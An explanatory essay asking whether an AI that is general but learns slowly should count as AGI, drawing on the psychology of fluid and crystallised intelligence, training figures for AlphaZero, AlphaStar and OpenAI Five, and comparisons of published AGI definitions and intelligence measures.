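# Should an AI that is general but learns slowly be called AGI? Fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence and takeoff

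## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general ability, unlike AI that does one kind of thing, such as playing chess. Researchers agree on about that much, but they disagree on other points, including whether an AGI has to learn fast.

The disagreement is easier to see with a hypothetical AI system, the *slow general learner*. It can eventually learn everything humanity knows, from plumbing to organic chemistry, but needs far more experience than a person to learn each thing. An apprentice might learn a trade in a few hundred jobs, while the system would need a few million to do the work equally well.

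One view is that an AI that is general but learns slowly is an AGI, because the term refers to general ability, regardless of how much practice it took to acquire. The other view is that it is not an AGI, because general intelligence means being able to pick up new things quickly, and a system that can't do so merely has a lot of knowledge.

Two people can agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. They care about the label mainly because of the predictions people base on it. Many people expect an AGI to be able to take over any job or to start improving itself, and it isn't obvious that a slow learner could do either.

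The history of the term slightly favours the first verdict. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field was becoming too narrow. They were reacting to projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else, and wanted a name for the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a put-down that made everyone with a more limited aim look frivolous. Both accounts contrast AGI with narrowness, and the slow general learner isn't narrow. But the original goal was also a *humanlike* machine, and people learn quickly, so the history can't settle the matter.

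The second verdict also has precedent. The online reference article *General intelligence* defines the term as whatever human brains have and chimpanzee brains lack that lets people learn an enormous range of subjects for which they have no instinct. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and picture a dam with a honeycomb inside it. This definition centres on learning but doesn't specify how fast the learning must be. A slow general learner also learns a huge range of subjects that nobody programmed into it, so ruling it out means adding a requirement that the learning be quick. Most of the argument is about whether to add that requirement.

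### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists drew a similar distinction among human abilities long before AI researchers such as François Chollet applied it to machines. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about and learn to solve problems for which one has no ready-made knowledge. *Crystallised intelligence* is stored knowledge and practised skill, together with the ability to apply them. The terms come from Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who in 1943 was trying to work out how to test adult intelligence. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, quotes his original definitions. Fluid ability is "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material is new or old. Crystallised ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field" that were formed through fluid ability but no longer need it. In a 1941 letter, Cattell compared crystallised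 ability to dead coral, whose outline still shows how far the living coral once extended.

Donald Hebb, who received that letter, was not entirely pleased, because he had presented much the same theory at a conference earlier that month. Hebb had spent two years testing brain-surgery patients in Montreal. One of them scored well above average on language tests and below average on most other tests. Hebb concluded that intellectual power is distinct from its lasting products. Cattell eventually credited him with two thirds of the theory, and Brown thinks the idea was originally Hebb's.

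One exchange between Cattell and Hebb bears directly on the slow general learner. Cattell asked whether Hebb meant that some adults' test scores were only "an empty shell". Hebb said no. He thought the scores were a valid index of something important in mature intelligence, and that an adult's "store of solutions" was a good part of what people mean by "intelligence". His view is close to the first verdict, which came eighty-odd years later, except that Hebb's adults had once had the power that built the store.

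John Horn, Cattell's student, had a puzzle that can be solved with either ability. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Somebody who has learned algebra can use crystallised ability, writing *x* for the number of one-legged patients, so that the number of shoes is *x* + 2 × (100 − *x*)/2, which is 100 whatever *x* is. A boy too young for algebra might use fluid ability to notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so the total is 100. An examiner who sees only the answer can't tell which ability the pupil used. Psychologists usually test fluid ability with abstract figure puzzles, such as Raven's matrices, and crystallised ability with questions of fact, according to Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence,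 and Need for Cognition*.

The two abilities also age differently. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 American adults aged 20 to 90 on the newest edition of the Wechsler scale, a widely used IQ test. Fluid reasoning was highest in the youngest group, aged 20 to 24. Verbal comprehension, the test's measure of crystallised ability, peaked at 45 to 54, held fairly steady into the early seventies and fell steeply only around 80. Each age group was made up of different people, all tested in the same period, so a generation's poorer schooling could be mistaken for an effect of age. To limit this, the researchers reweighted the groups to the same levels of education.

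Two abilities turned out to be too few. Horn, and later John Carroll, who reanalysed a large amount of older test data, each arrived at much the same list of eight to ten, including processing speed and long-term storage and retrieval (Kaufman, 2021, *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*). Psychologists now combine this work in the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*. In this model, solving a novel puzzle (fluid reasoning) and learning something permanently (long-term storage) are separate abilities even in humans, so people should be careful when they apply these terms to AI.

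Carroll's version has a further tier on top, a single general factor called *g*. Statisticians derive it from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Horn was sure that nothing in the brain corresponds to *g*. Carroll was inclined to think something does, though he granted that *g* might be a mathematical artefact. McGrew, who worked with both men, likens the joint name to an "arranged marriage" in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023). A test developer brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and both Horn and Carroll came to dislike the agreement it implied.

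*Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* (Ghisletta and Lecerf, 2018) reports that critics of the two-way split think fluid ability overlaps very heavily with *g* and crystallised ability adds little. An advocate of the second verdict could argue that if fluid ability is more or less the same thing as general intelligence, a system that falls short on it falls short of general intelligence. But *g* summarises differences among people, who all learn in roughly the same way over roughly the same lifespan. Nobody who has taken the tests knew everything and learned slowly, so *g* is no guide to classifying a system that does.

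### Why the abilities go together in people

People who score well on fluid tests tend to score well on crystallised ones. Cattell, who published what he called a critical experiment on his theory in 1963, explained the link as a kind of investment, in which people use fluid ability to learn and so build up crystallised ability. As Scherrer and colleagues describe the theory, what somebody knows at a given age is the accumulated result of years of this investment, and also depends on interest, memory and the chance to learn.

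Studies that follow people over time support the theory less strongly than its standing suggests. Scherrer and colleagues found eight earlier studies of young people, with mixed results. In their own study, which tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, the pupils who began with more fluid ability did not gain significantly more crystallised ability, though a year is a short interval. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes a rival account, the *mutualism* model, in which each ability helps the other to grow. The two abilities are clearly linked, even in old age. Knowledge holds up better than reasoning on average, but the people who lose the most fluid ability also add the least to their knowledge, according to the Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge*.

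Whatever the mechanism, two limits help to tie the abilities together in people: a life is short, and memory holds only so much. Somebody who needs ten times as many examples as the next person will know much less at forty, because both have had the same forty years. Very roughly,

knowledge gained = amount of experience × knowledge gained per unit of experience,

up to whatever the learner's memory can hold. The second term is a crude stand-in for *sample efficiency*, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The first term doesn't vary much among people of the same age, so differences in the second leave a clear mark on the total, alongside schooling and interest.

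For a machine, the first term can be almost any size. If a machine learns a thousandth as much from each example as a person does, but sees a thousand times as many, it learns as much overall. With a larger memory, it can then come to know more than any one person. In practice it would need even more examples, because the thousandth example of something usually teaches less than the first. This scale is realistic, since developers train language models on trillions of words, while someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about seven billion in eighty years.

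Exam results are poor evidence of how fast a machine learns, because a machine has time to learn a great deal slowly. A person doesn't, so it is safe to guess that someone who knows law, medicine and number theory learns fast.

### How a language model learns

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do most of their learning before anyone uses them. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results. When a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests, this is called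 *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The developers then usually stop changing the parameters and release the model. It can still learn from the current prompt or session, for example from a manual the user has pasted in or an error message from its last attempt. This is called *in-context learning*. It doesn't change the parameters, so the next session starts without anything the model learned unless somebody saves notes. A system that kept such lessons after release and built on them would be doing *continual learning*.

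Pretraining corresponds only loosely to crystallised intelligence, and in-context learning only loosely to fluid intelligence, because a model gets its skill at in-context learning from training. A model that has practised on thousands of programming tasks may adapt smoothly to a new one because it resembles the old ones, but then struggle with a less familiar one. In 2026, people debated how much of models' apparent fluid intelligence depends on this resemblance to practised tasks, including in the essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*.

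### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. People describe it by its speed, which could be weeks or decades, and its shape, such as one jump or a long climb. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually cite *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and each improved AI does that research better. Each round produces a more capable researcher but also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so progress speeds up only if the added capability more than makes up for the harder discoveries that remain.

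A slow general learner might get stuck in this loop. Research is about things nobody knows yet, so there may not be a million worked examples to learn from, and each new one may require an expensive experiment. If progress in AI depends on learning a lot from a few surprising results, such a system could know everything in the literature and still add little to it. But much AI research is fairly routine. People try the obvious next things and keep what works. A slow learner that knew enough and kept trying might manage that, and it might find a way to learn faster.

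## In what ways can a general system be slow?

The slow general learner is slow in the sense that it has low sample efficiency, so it needs a lot of experience to learn each thing. People also call AI systems slow for other reasons, and an argument that is sound for one kind of slowness can fail for another.

A system may have a long *wall-clock learning time*, the calendar time it takes to learn. It can also think slowly, taking an hour to give an answer that a person gives in a minute. Its developers may retrain it only once a year, so that it has no information about the past eleven months. People often also call a system slow when its learning uses so much computing that few people can afford it, though this is a matter of cost.

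A system can have any of these faults without the others. A program that mastered a new board game after watching ten matches, but took a day over every move, would learn efficiently but think slowly. A hospital's diagnostic model might be able to learn to recognise a new disease overnight, given enough scans, and still miss it until January if the hospital doesn't update the model until then.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it no knowledge of the games beyond their rules, and trained a separate copy for each one (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

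| Game | Games played against itself | Total training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours |

AlphaZero's sample efficiency was terrible by human standards. Somebody who played twenty games of chess a day for fifty years would play 365,000, less than a hundredth of AlphaZero's total. Yet AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the previous year's best chess program in an afternoon.

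AlphaZero's thinking time was a separate setting. It spent 40 milliseconds on each chess move in training and had a minute in matches, 1,500 times as long. The two kinds of slowness interact here, because a program that learns by playing has to think in order to practise. At a minute a move, the same machines would have needed about a year and a half to play those 44 million games. The training also took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips playing the games and another 64 adjusting the network.

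### From experience to calendar time

A machine can need a lot of experience and still learn quickly because it can practise in many copies at once, and sometimes faster than life. Roughly,

wall-clock time = experience needed ÷ (parallel copies × speed relative to real time).

Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill, about half a year of full-time work, and a system needs 2,500 times as much experience, or 2.5 million hours. If its developers can simulate the work, run 10,000 copies and speed each one up tenfold, they gather 100,000 hours of experience every hour, and the system learns the skill in 25 hours. If the same system, just as inefficient, has to learn from one live project, with a single copy working round the clock at normal speed, it needs about 285 years.

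The same formula applies to AlphaZero. Playing 44 million games of eighty moves each, one after another at a minute a move, would take about 6,700 years. AlphaZero's practice games took about three seconds each, so it must have played about four thousand at a time to finish in nine hours.

Only the product of copies and speed matters, so developers can trade one for the other. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe running practice games at about half normal speed so that the machines could run slightly more than twice as many. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play in ten months, or 54,000 years of practice per calendar year.

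Running more copies of a system at once shortens the time it takes to learn but doesn't reduce the total cost, because someone still has to pay for every hour of practice. Low sample efficiency therefore tends to make learning more expensive even when it doesn't make it take longer.

The formula holds only if developers can gather the experience in parallel and faster than real time. Even then, learning takes a minimum amount of time because it happens in rounds, in which the system tries something, adjusts, and tries again. AlphaZero's network went through 700,000 adjustments one after another, at about twenty a second. Extra machines can add experience to each round, but the rounds still have to run in order. This hardly matters when a game takes seconds, but if each round means waiting five years for the results of a drug trial, ten rounds take fifty years, however many trials run side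 by side.

Developers can reduce the minimum time a system needs to learn by training it on partial results. A game of Dota lasts about 45 minutes, but Berner and colleagues' machines sent off data after every 34 seconds of play, and the system earned credit for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. A drug company could do something similar with early blood tests, provided the tests predict who recovers.

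### How inefficient was AlphaStar?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a common example of slow learning. Some people who deny that such systems have general intelligence say that it needed 60,000 years of self-play and that humans learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. DeepMind's paper contains neither number, and its figures imply a lower total.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in two stages. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong players, which is about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. After this stage, it placed above 84% of ranked humans. It then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days in a league of twelve agents. Three were the main players, one for each of the game's races, and the other nine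 looked for weaknesses. The main players finished above 99.8% of ranked humans.

Each of the twelve agents had 16,000 matches running at once, so the league had 192,000. At normal speed, 44 days of that comes to about 23,000 years of play. The matches would have had to run at more than two and a half times normal speed to reach 60,000 years, and they probably ran slower than normal. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, converts DeepMind's figures to a common scale to compare them with Tencent's own system. The converted figures imply that each agent received about 25,000 new steps of play a second, or 1.6 from each match. AlphaStar took about 2.7 steps a second in live games. If its steps were about as long in training, the matches ran at roughly 60% of normal speed, and the total was nearer 13,000 years, or 1,100 for each agent.

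DeepMind's figures in years are lower still. Its *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version, reports up to 200 years of play per agent in 14 days. Vinyals also put the later version at roughly 200 years, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. His figure looks low even for a single agent, given how many matches the paper describes.

The ratio of 2,500 has a second problem. It comes from dividing 60,000 years by 23 years of human practice, and the 23 years is a deliberate overestimate that has a professional playing sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, report that professionals practise six to nine hours a day, six days a week, and often have a decade or more of experience with such games. Ten years at that rate is about 23,000 hours, or less than three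 years of continuous play. The ratio then depends on whose practice counts:

| What counts as AlphaStar's practice | Years of play | Ratio to a professional's practice |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, by Vinyals's estimate | 200 | about 75 |
| One agent, from the paper's figures | 1,100 | about 400 |
| The whole league, from the paper's figures | 13,000 | about 5,000 |

Comparing one agent with one person seems fairest. A professional's opponents have also practised for years, and we don't add their hours to his. So 400 is probably a better figure than 2,500, though it is rough and leaves out the recorded games. AlphaStar was very inefficient by any of these counts. But it reached that level in 44 days, plus however long the imitation stage took, while a professional often needs a decade.

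Han and colleagues give an example of why a system like AlphaStar needs more practice than a human. A human player can read in the instructions that the Hydralisk unit is good against the Mutalisk, and that building a Hydralisk requires a certain den, which requires a certain upgrade. The player can then confirm this in a few matches. AlphaStar has no instructions to read, so it has to discover each of these facts from an enormous number of games.

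They also trained with fewer copies, so their system took in new experience at one seventy-third of AlphaStar's rate. When they followed AlphaStar's recipe at that scale, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and explored little else. Under the formula, it should have reached the same skill later, but it didn't. They eventually trained a strong player in 57 days, which beat two Grandmaster-level humans 7–0 and 4–1, but they had to hand-code some of the game's logic and set up more varied opponents. This player had about a fiftieth of AlphaStar's experience, though it also had less to learn, since it played one race on one map.

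The cost of AlphaStar's inefficiency was moderate. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that an outsider would pay about $3.2 million to repeat the training at cloud prices. This covers only the AI chips, not the ordinary processors that ran the games or any failed attempts. Spread over 13,000 years of play, it is about three cents an hour. At that price, the 2.5 million hours in the example above would cost around $70,000. StarCraft is cheap to practise because it already runs on a computer, and an hour of practice at surgery would cost much more.

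### Gaps between retrainings

AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended. A few weeks before its test against the public, the game's publisher changed the set of competitive maps. The team had AlphaStar play only on the four of the seven maps it had trained on, rather than retrain it. A human professional would have had to learn the other three.

OpenAI had a similar problem with Dota, whose publisher changed the game from time to time. The team moved OpenAI Five to a new version only eight days before the match against the world champions. Training from scratch would have taken months. Berner and colleagues instead used techniques they called *surgery* to transfer the old network's skill to a network that fitted the new game, then continued training. They did this more than twenty times in ten months. So the length of the gap depends on both how fast the system learns and how much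 of its old learning survives a change.

How much a gap matters depends on how quickly the world changes. After beating the champions, OpenAI Five played anyone who wanted a game over four days. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it, and it lost 42 of 7,257 games, so the public didn't find a reliable way to exploit it, though four days isn't long. AlphaStar's test is even weaker evidence because it played under anonymous accounts. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, this didn't directly measure how it would fare against people who could study it over repeated games.

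### Which kinds of work allow fast practice?

Games are the easy case for a slow learner. For other work, the difficulty depends on whether the experience can be simulated, whether many copies can gather it at once, or whether somebody has to live through it.

Programming and mathematics are like games in that a computer can set a problem, run the attempt and check the result. Developers can therefore run as many copies as they can pay for, as fast as the machines allow, so a system that needs 2,500 times as much practice as a person may still learn sooner. However, the simulation has to be accurate, because a system that practises selling to simulated customers will learn what works on them, which may not work on real ones.

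Other work happens at normal speed but in many places at once, such as driving, translation or answering customers' complaints. Ten thousand copies working in real time would gather the 2.5 million hours in 250 hours, or a little over ten days. They would also see things that a single person almost never sees. If a driver meets a strange hazard once in a hundred years, a fleet of 10,000 cars meets it about a hundred times a year. The limits are the number of customers or cars, and whether the copies may share what they learn. Thousands of psychotherapy sessions take place every day, for example, but they are confidential. Where recordings exist, the system can also learn from experience that people have already had, as AlphaStar did.

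The remaining case is experience that comes only once and at its own pace. A company goes through a particular merger once, and ten thousand copies of an assistant can't each spend a separate week getting used to the same new manager. Here copies × speed is stuck at about one, so how fast the system learns depends only on its sample efficiency. If a person needs ten hours to learn how a client likes things done, a system that is 2,500 times less sample-efficient needs 25,000 hours, or nearly three years.

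Most jobs mix all of these. A lawyer can learn the law from books and practise arguments in mock trials, but has to find out in court what annoys a particular judge. A slow learner will do better at the last part if it can carry over more of what it learned elsewhere, as OpenAI Five carried its skill from one version of Dota to the next. A system that has already dealt with thousands of judges may need very little experience of the next one if she is much like the others. If she isn't, it may not learn enough about her before she retires.

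## What do the main definitions of AGI say about a slow learner?

Some definitions of AGI set a standard for how well a system does a wide range of tasks, and others for how well it learns. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI, and this already happens with real systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that the generative AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it outperformed well-educated adults at many cognitive tasks. Only the performance definitions supported the claim. Psychological test batteries and definitions based on learning new skills did not, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so somebody else might score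 them differently, but the definitions clearly don't all measure the same thing.

The slow general learner is an easier case because we can stipulate the facts. Suppose it has already learned everything humanity knows and thinks at least as fast as a person, but needs 2,500 times as much experience to learn anything new.

A slow learner does fairly well under the oldest definitions of AGI, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces. Mark Gubrud, who used the term first, wrote in 1997 of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. "Speed" could mean speed of learning, but for a brain it more naturally means speed of thought. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited. In that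 book, AGI includes the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. Neither definition limits how much experience the learning may take.

### Performance definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skills, so a slow learner qualifies if it outperforms humans at most of that work.

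Whether a slow learner is an AGI under this definition depends on how much paid work involves learning on the job. A translator can learn nearly everything she needs in advance, while a manager has to get to know her own team. The slow learner can do most paid work, and is therefore an AGI, if 70% of that work by value is like the translator's, but not if only 30% is. The definition also requires the system to be "autonomous". A system whose developers have to collect a million new examples whenever a job changes is not very autonomous, even if it does the job superbly between changes.

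Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems by their generality and by their performance relative to skilled adults. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Competent AGI corresponds to what most people had previously meant by AGI. A system counts as general if it can do a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", as quoted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking.

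So learning new skills is one of the tasks, and whether a slow learner passes it depends on how an examiner marks it. The system passes if she lets it practise for as long as it needs and then compares its final skill with that of skilled adults, but it fails if she gives everyone the same twenty examples. The weight of the learning task also matters. If a Competent system only has to reach the 50th percentile on *most* tasks, the slow learner can fail this one and still count as Competent. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, describes metacognitive abilities as prerequisites for generality, and a system can't make up for lacking a prerequisite by doing well elsewhere.

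In Google DeepMind's newer framework, Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and learning. They propose testing each faculty separately and comparing the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The people and the system would get the same instructions and the same number of examples. If a learning task gave everybody 200 sentences of an invented language and then asked them to translate new ones, the slow learner, which might need half a million sentences, would score below nearly all of the adults.

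Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They count learning as a faculty, so their definition rules out the slow learner about as clearly as any performance definition does. For now this is rather theoretical, because they list learning among the faculties that still lacked good tests in March 2026. They treat slow thinking differently, in that response speed is not one of their faculties. They still recommend measuring it across all of them, since an assistant that takes six hours to book a flight is less useful than one that takes a minute.

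In 2023, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, defined AGI relative to a length of time instead of by a single threshold. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI beats them at tasks that take them a minute, and a one-month AGI beats them at projects that take them a month.

Under Ngo's definition, the slow learner probably qualifies for short times and fails for long ones. An expert with an hour to spend can't learn much about the task, so she relies on what she already knows, and the slow learner knows more. With a month, she can spend ten hours learning a client's preferences and still have about 150 working hours to apply them. The slow learner would have barely begun to learn those preferences by the end of the month. Somewhere between an hour and a month, what the expert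 learns during the task may begin to outweigh what the system knew beforehand. That point probably comes early in managing people and late in mathematics, where most of what an expert needs is already in the literature. The definition therefore gives a more informative answer than yes or no, but it doesn't specify which *t* a system must reach to be called simply "AGI".

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

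*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, and a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities, each worth 10%, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

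The speed tests measure how quickly a system does simple things it already knows how to do, such as reading a passage, copying text, reacting to a signal and comparing two numbers. A slow general learner can do all of these quickly, so it still gets the full 10% for speed.

Learning comes under long-term memory storage. The examiner presents new material, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story, the hobbies of several fictional people or a procedure for cleaning data. The examiner then tests the system on it in a separate session, often after the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences. An educated adult can learn most such material from one or very few presentations, but a system that needs 2,500 presentations scores zero.

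A slow learner that fails only on storage gets 10% for each of the other nine abilities, and a total of 90% isn't AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with this score to a person with amnesia. They warn that the high total would hide how limited the system was, so they recommend publishing all ten marks along with it. The slow learner's enormous knowledge can't make up the missing 10%. The standard is one well-educated adult, so even someone who knows all of organic chemistry gets at most 10% for general knowledge.

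The slow learner might lose a few other marks. On-the-spot reasoning includes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is worth 1%. The player has to work out the rule for sorting cards, and notice when it changes, from being told only "right" or "wrong". To pass, a system must make fewer than 15 errors. This comes closer than anything else in the scheme to a direct test of sample efficiency, because it limits how many errors the system can learn from.

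| What the system fails | Score |
|---|---|
| Card sorting only | 99% |
| Long-term memory storage only | 90% |
| Storage and card sorting | 89% |
| Storage and all on-the-spot reasoning | 80% |

The 99% points to a weakness in the scheme. It is a good test of whether a system retains information, but a poor test of how much practice the system needs to acquire a skill. A system that remembers every fact after one hearing but needs a million miles of practice to learn to drive would do well on the storage tests, since nearly all of them test recall and hardly any test skill learning. It might lose only the mark for card sorting.

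A system that saved notes would cause a similar problem, because it could remember a phone number just by writing it down. Hendrycks and colleagues ban outside tools such as internet search from the storage tests, and they regard keeping everything in a very long prompt as a workaround, not real memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any tools built into it. A slow learner with a built-in notebook could therefore fail under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule but pass under Burnell and colleagues'.

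The scheme gives on-the-spot reasoning, its version of fluid intelligence, no more weight than hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reasoning predicts people's performance on other mental tests very well, but they see no guarantee that it does so for AI. They also keep AGI separate from economic value. They mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone makes billions without being intelligent. They call an AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people "Replacement AI", which could come before or after AGI. A slow learner that scored 90% might put a great many people out of work if it were cheap enough to train.

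### Learning definitions

A definition can make learning central and still include slow learners. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, urged his colleagues to aim for general-purpose "educable systems" that could learn, and be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. A slow general learner fits this description because Nilsson set no limit on how long its education could take.

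If an apprentice learns a trade in 300 jobs, the slow learner needs 750,000. A teacher who supervised five jobs a day, 250 days a year, would take 600 years to get through them. In practice the system would have to learn from recordings and simulations, so it would only just count as "educable" in the ordinary sense.

At the other extreme, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists problems that researchers must solve before anyone can credibly claim to have built AGI. One of them is learning tasks from about as much experience as a human needs, so a slow learner fails by definition. Most definitions based on learning fall between these two extremes. Under them, a system scores lower the more slowly it learns, and they differ mainly in what counts as slow.

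*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins by asking whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. This is much like the question about the slow learner. Legg and Hutter answer that it depends on the time allowed. They argue that coping with a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while coping with it in the very long run may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might be enough. They conclude that intelligence is "the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible" within the limits of the problem.

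They then put this into a formula. An *agent*, which can be any system that acts, takes turns with an *environment*, which can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that a computer could simulate. On each turn the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ over all time. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment counts half as much for every extra bit it takes to describe. The sum covers infinitely many environments and nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns hardly any reward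 outside chess.

Slow learning reduces the score when rewards come early. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round and earns a reward for switching from its previous choice. The reward in round *k* is 2^(−*k*), halving each time. An agent that learns to switch after three rounds can still earn an eighth of the total, but one that takes twenty rounds has only about a millionth left to earn.

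A slow start matters less when there is plenty of reward still to come. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick starter leads by 90 to 36. But the explorer gains 0.1 on it in every later round, so it catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at round 1,000. If the switching game began with a million unrewarded rounds, in which a light showed the agent which choice would have been rewarded, a slow learner that needed a million rounds would lose no reward.

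However, these generous environments carry less weight. The rule about a million practice rounds makes the game's description longer, and even ten extra bits would cut the game's weight to about a thousandth. So a slow learner will tend to score lower than a fast one that starts with the same knowledge.

The formula doesn't penalise an agent for what it knew before the first round. This helps the slow general learner, which can collect rewards immediately in any environment it has already mastered. People usually judge each other's intelligence the same way, after years of learning. But the slow learner will do badly in simple environments that are new to it, and the formula gives simple environments the most weight. It is unclear whether it would score above or below a person. Legg and Hutter didn't know how high a human would score, and suggested that the score might not be very high compared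 with some learning algorithms.

The formula counts rounds, not seconds or computing power. Legg and Hutter reject computing efficiency as part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They accept that their measure rewards "data efficiency".

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object to leaving time out of measures of intelligence. They question whether a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They also point out that ignoring time makes building an intelligent machine look easier than it is, because a program could search through every possibility.

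Their test puts the agent in a very simple environment for one microsecond, then moves it through a series of others, each lasting 1.5 times as long as the one before. The environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random averages zero. The final score is the average over all the environments.

Suppose one agent needs a minute in each environment and another needs a month, and each scores zero if it gets less time than it needs and 0.5 otherwise. The time allowed per environment starts at a microsecond and grows to a minute after 45 environments and a month after 71. A test that runs for a year gets through 74 environments, so the minute-long learner scores in 29 of them and averages 0.20, while the month-long learner scores in three and averages 0.02. If the test ran for a century, the averages would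 be 0.24 and 0.09, and with unlimited time both would approach 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less the longer the test runs.

This clock measures real time, so a machine can make up for poor sample efficiency by acting quickly. If the slow general learner needs 2,500 times as much experience as a person but acts 100,000 times as fast, it gets that experience in a fortieth of the time and outscores the person. This requires the environment to keep up, and the test assumes that it responds immediately. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts actions instead of time. Acting fast doesn't help in that version, so the same machine does badly. They don't set a pass mark for either version.

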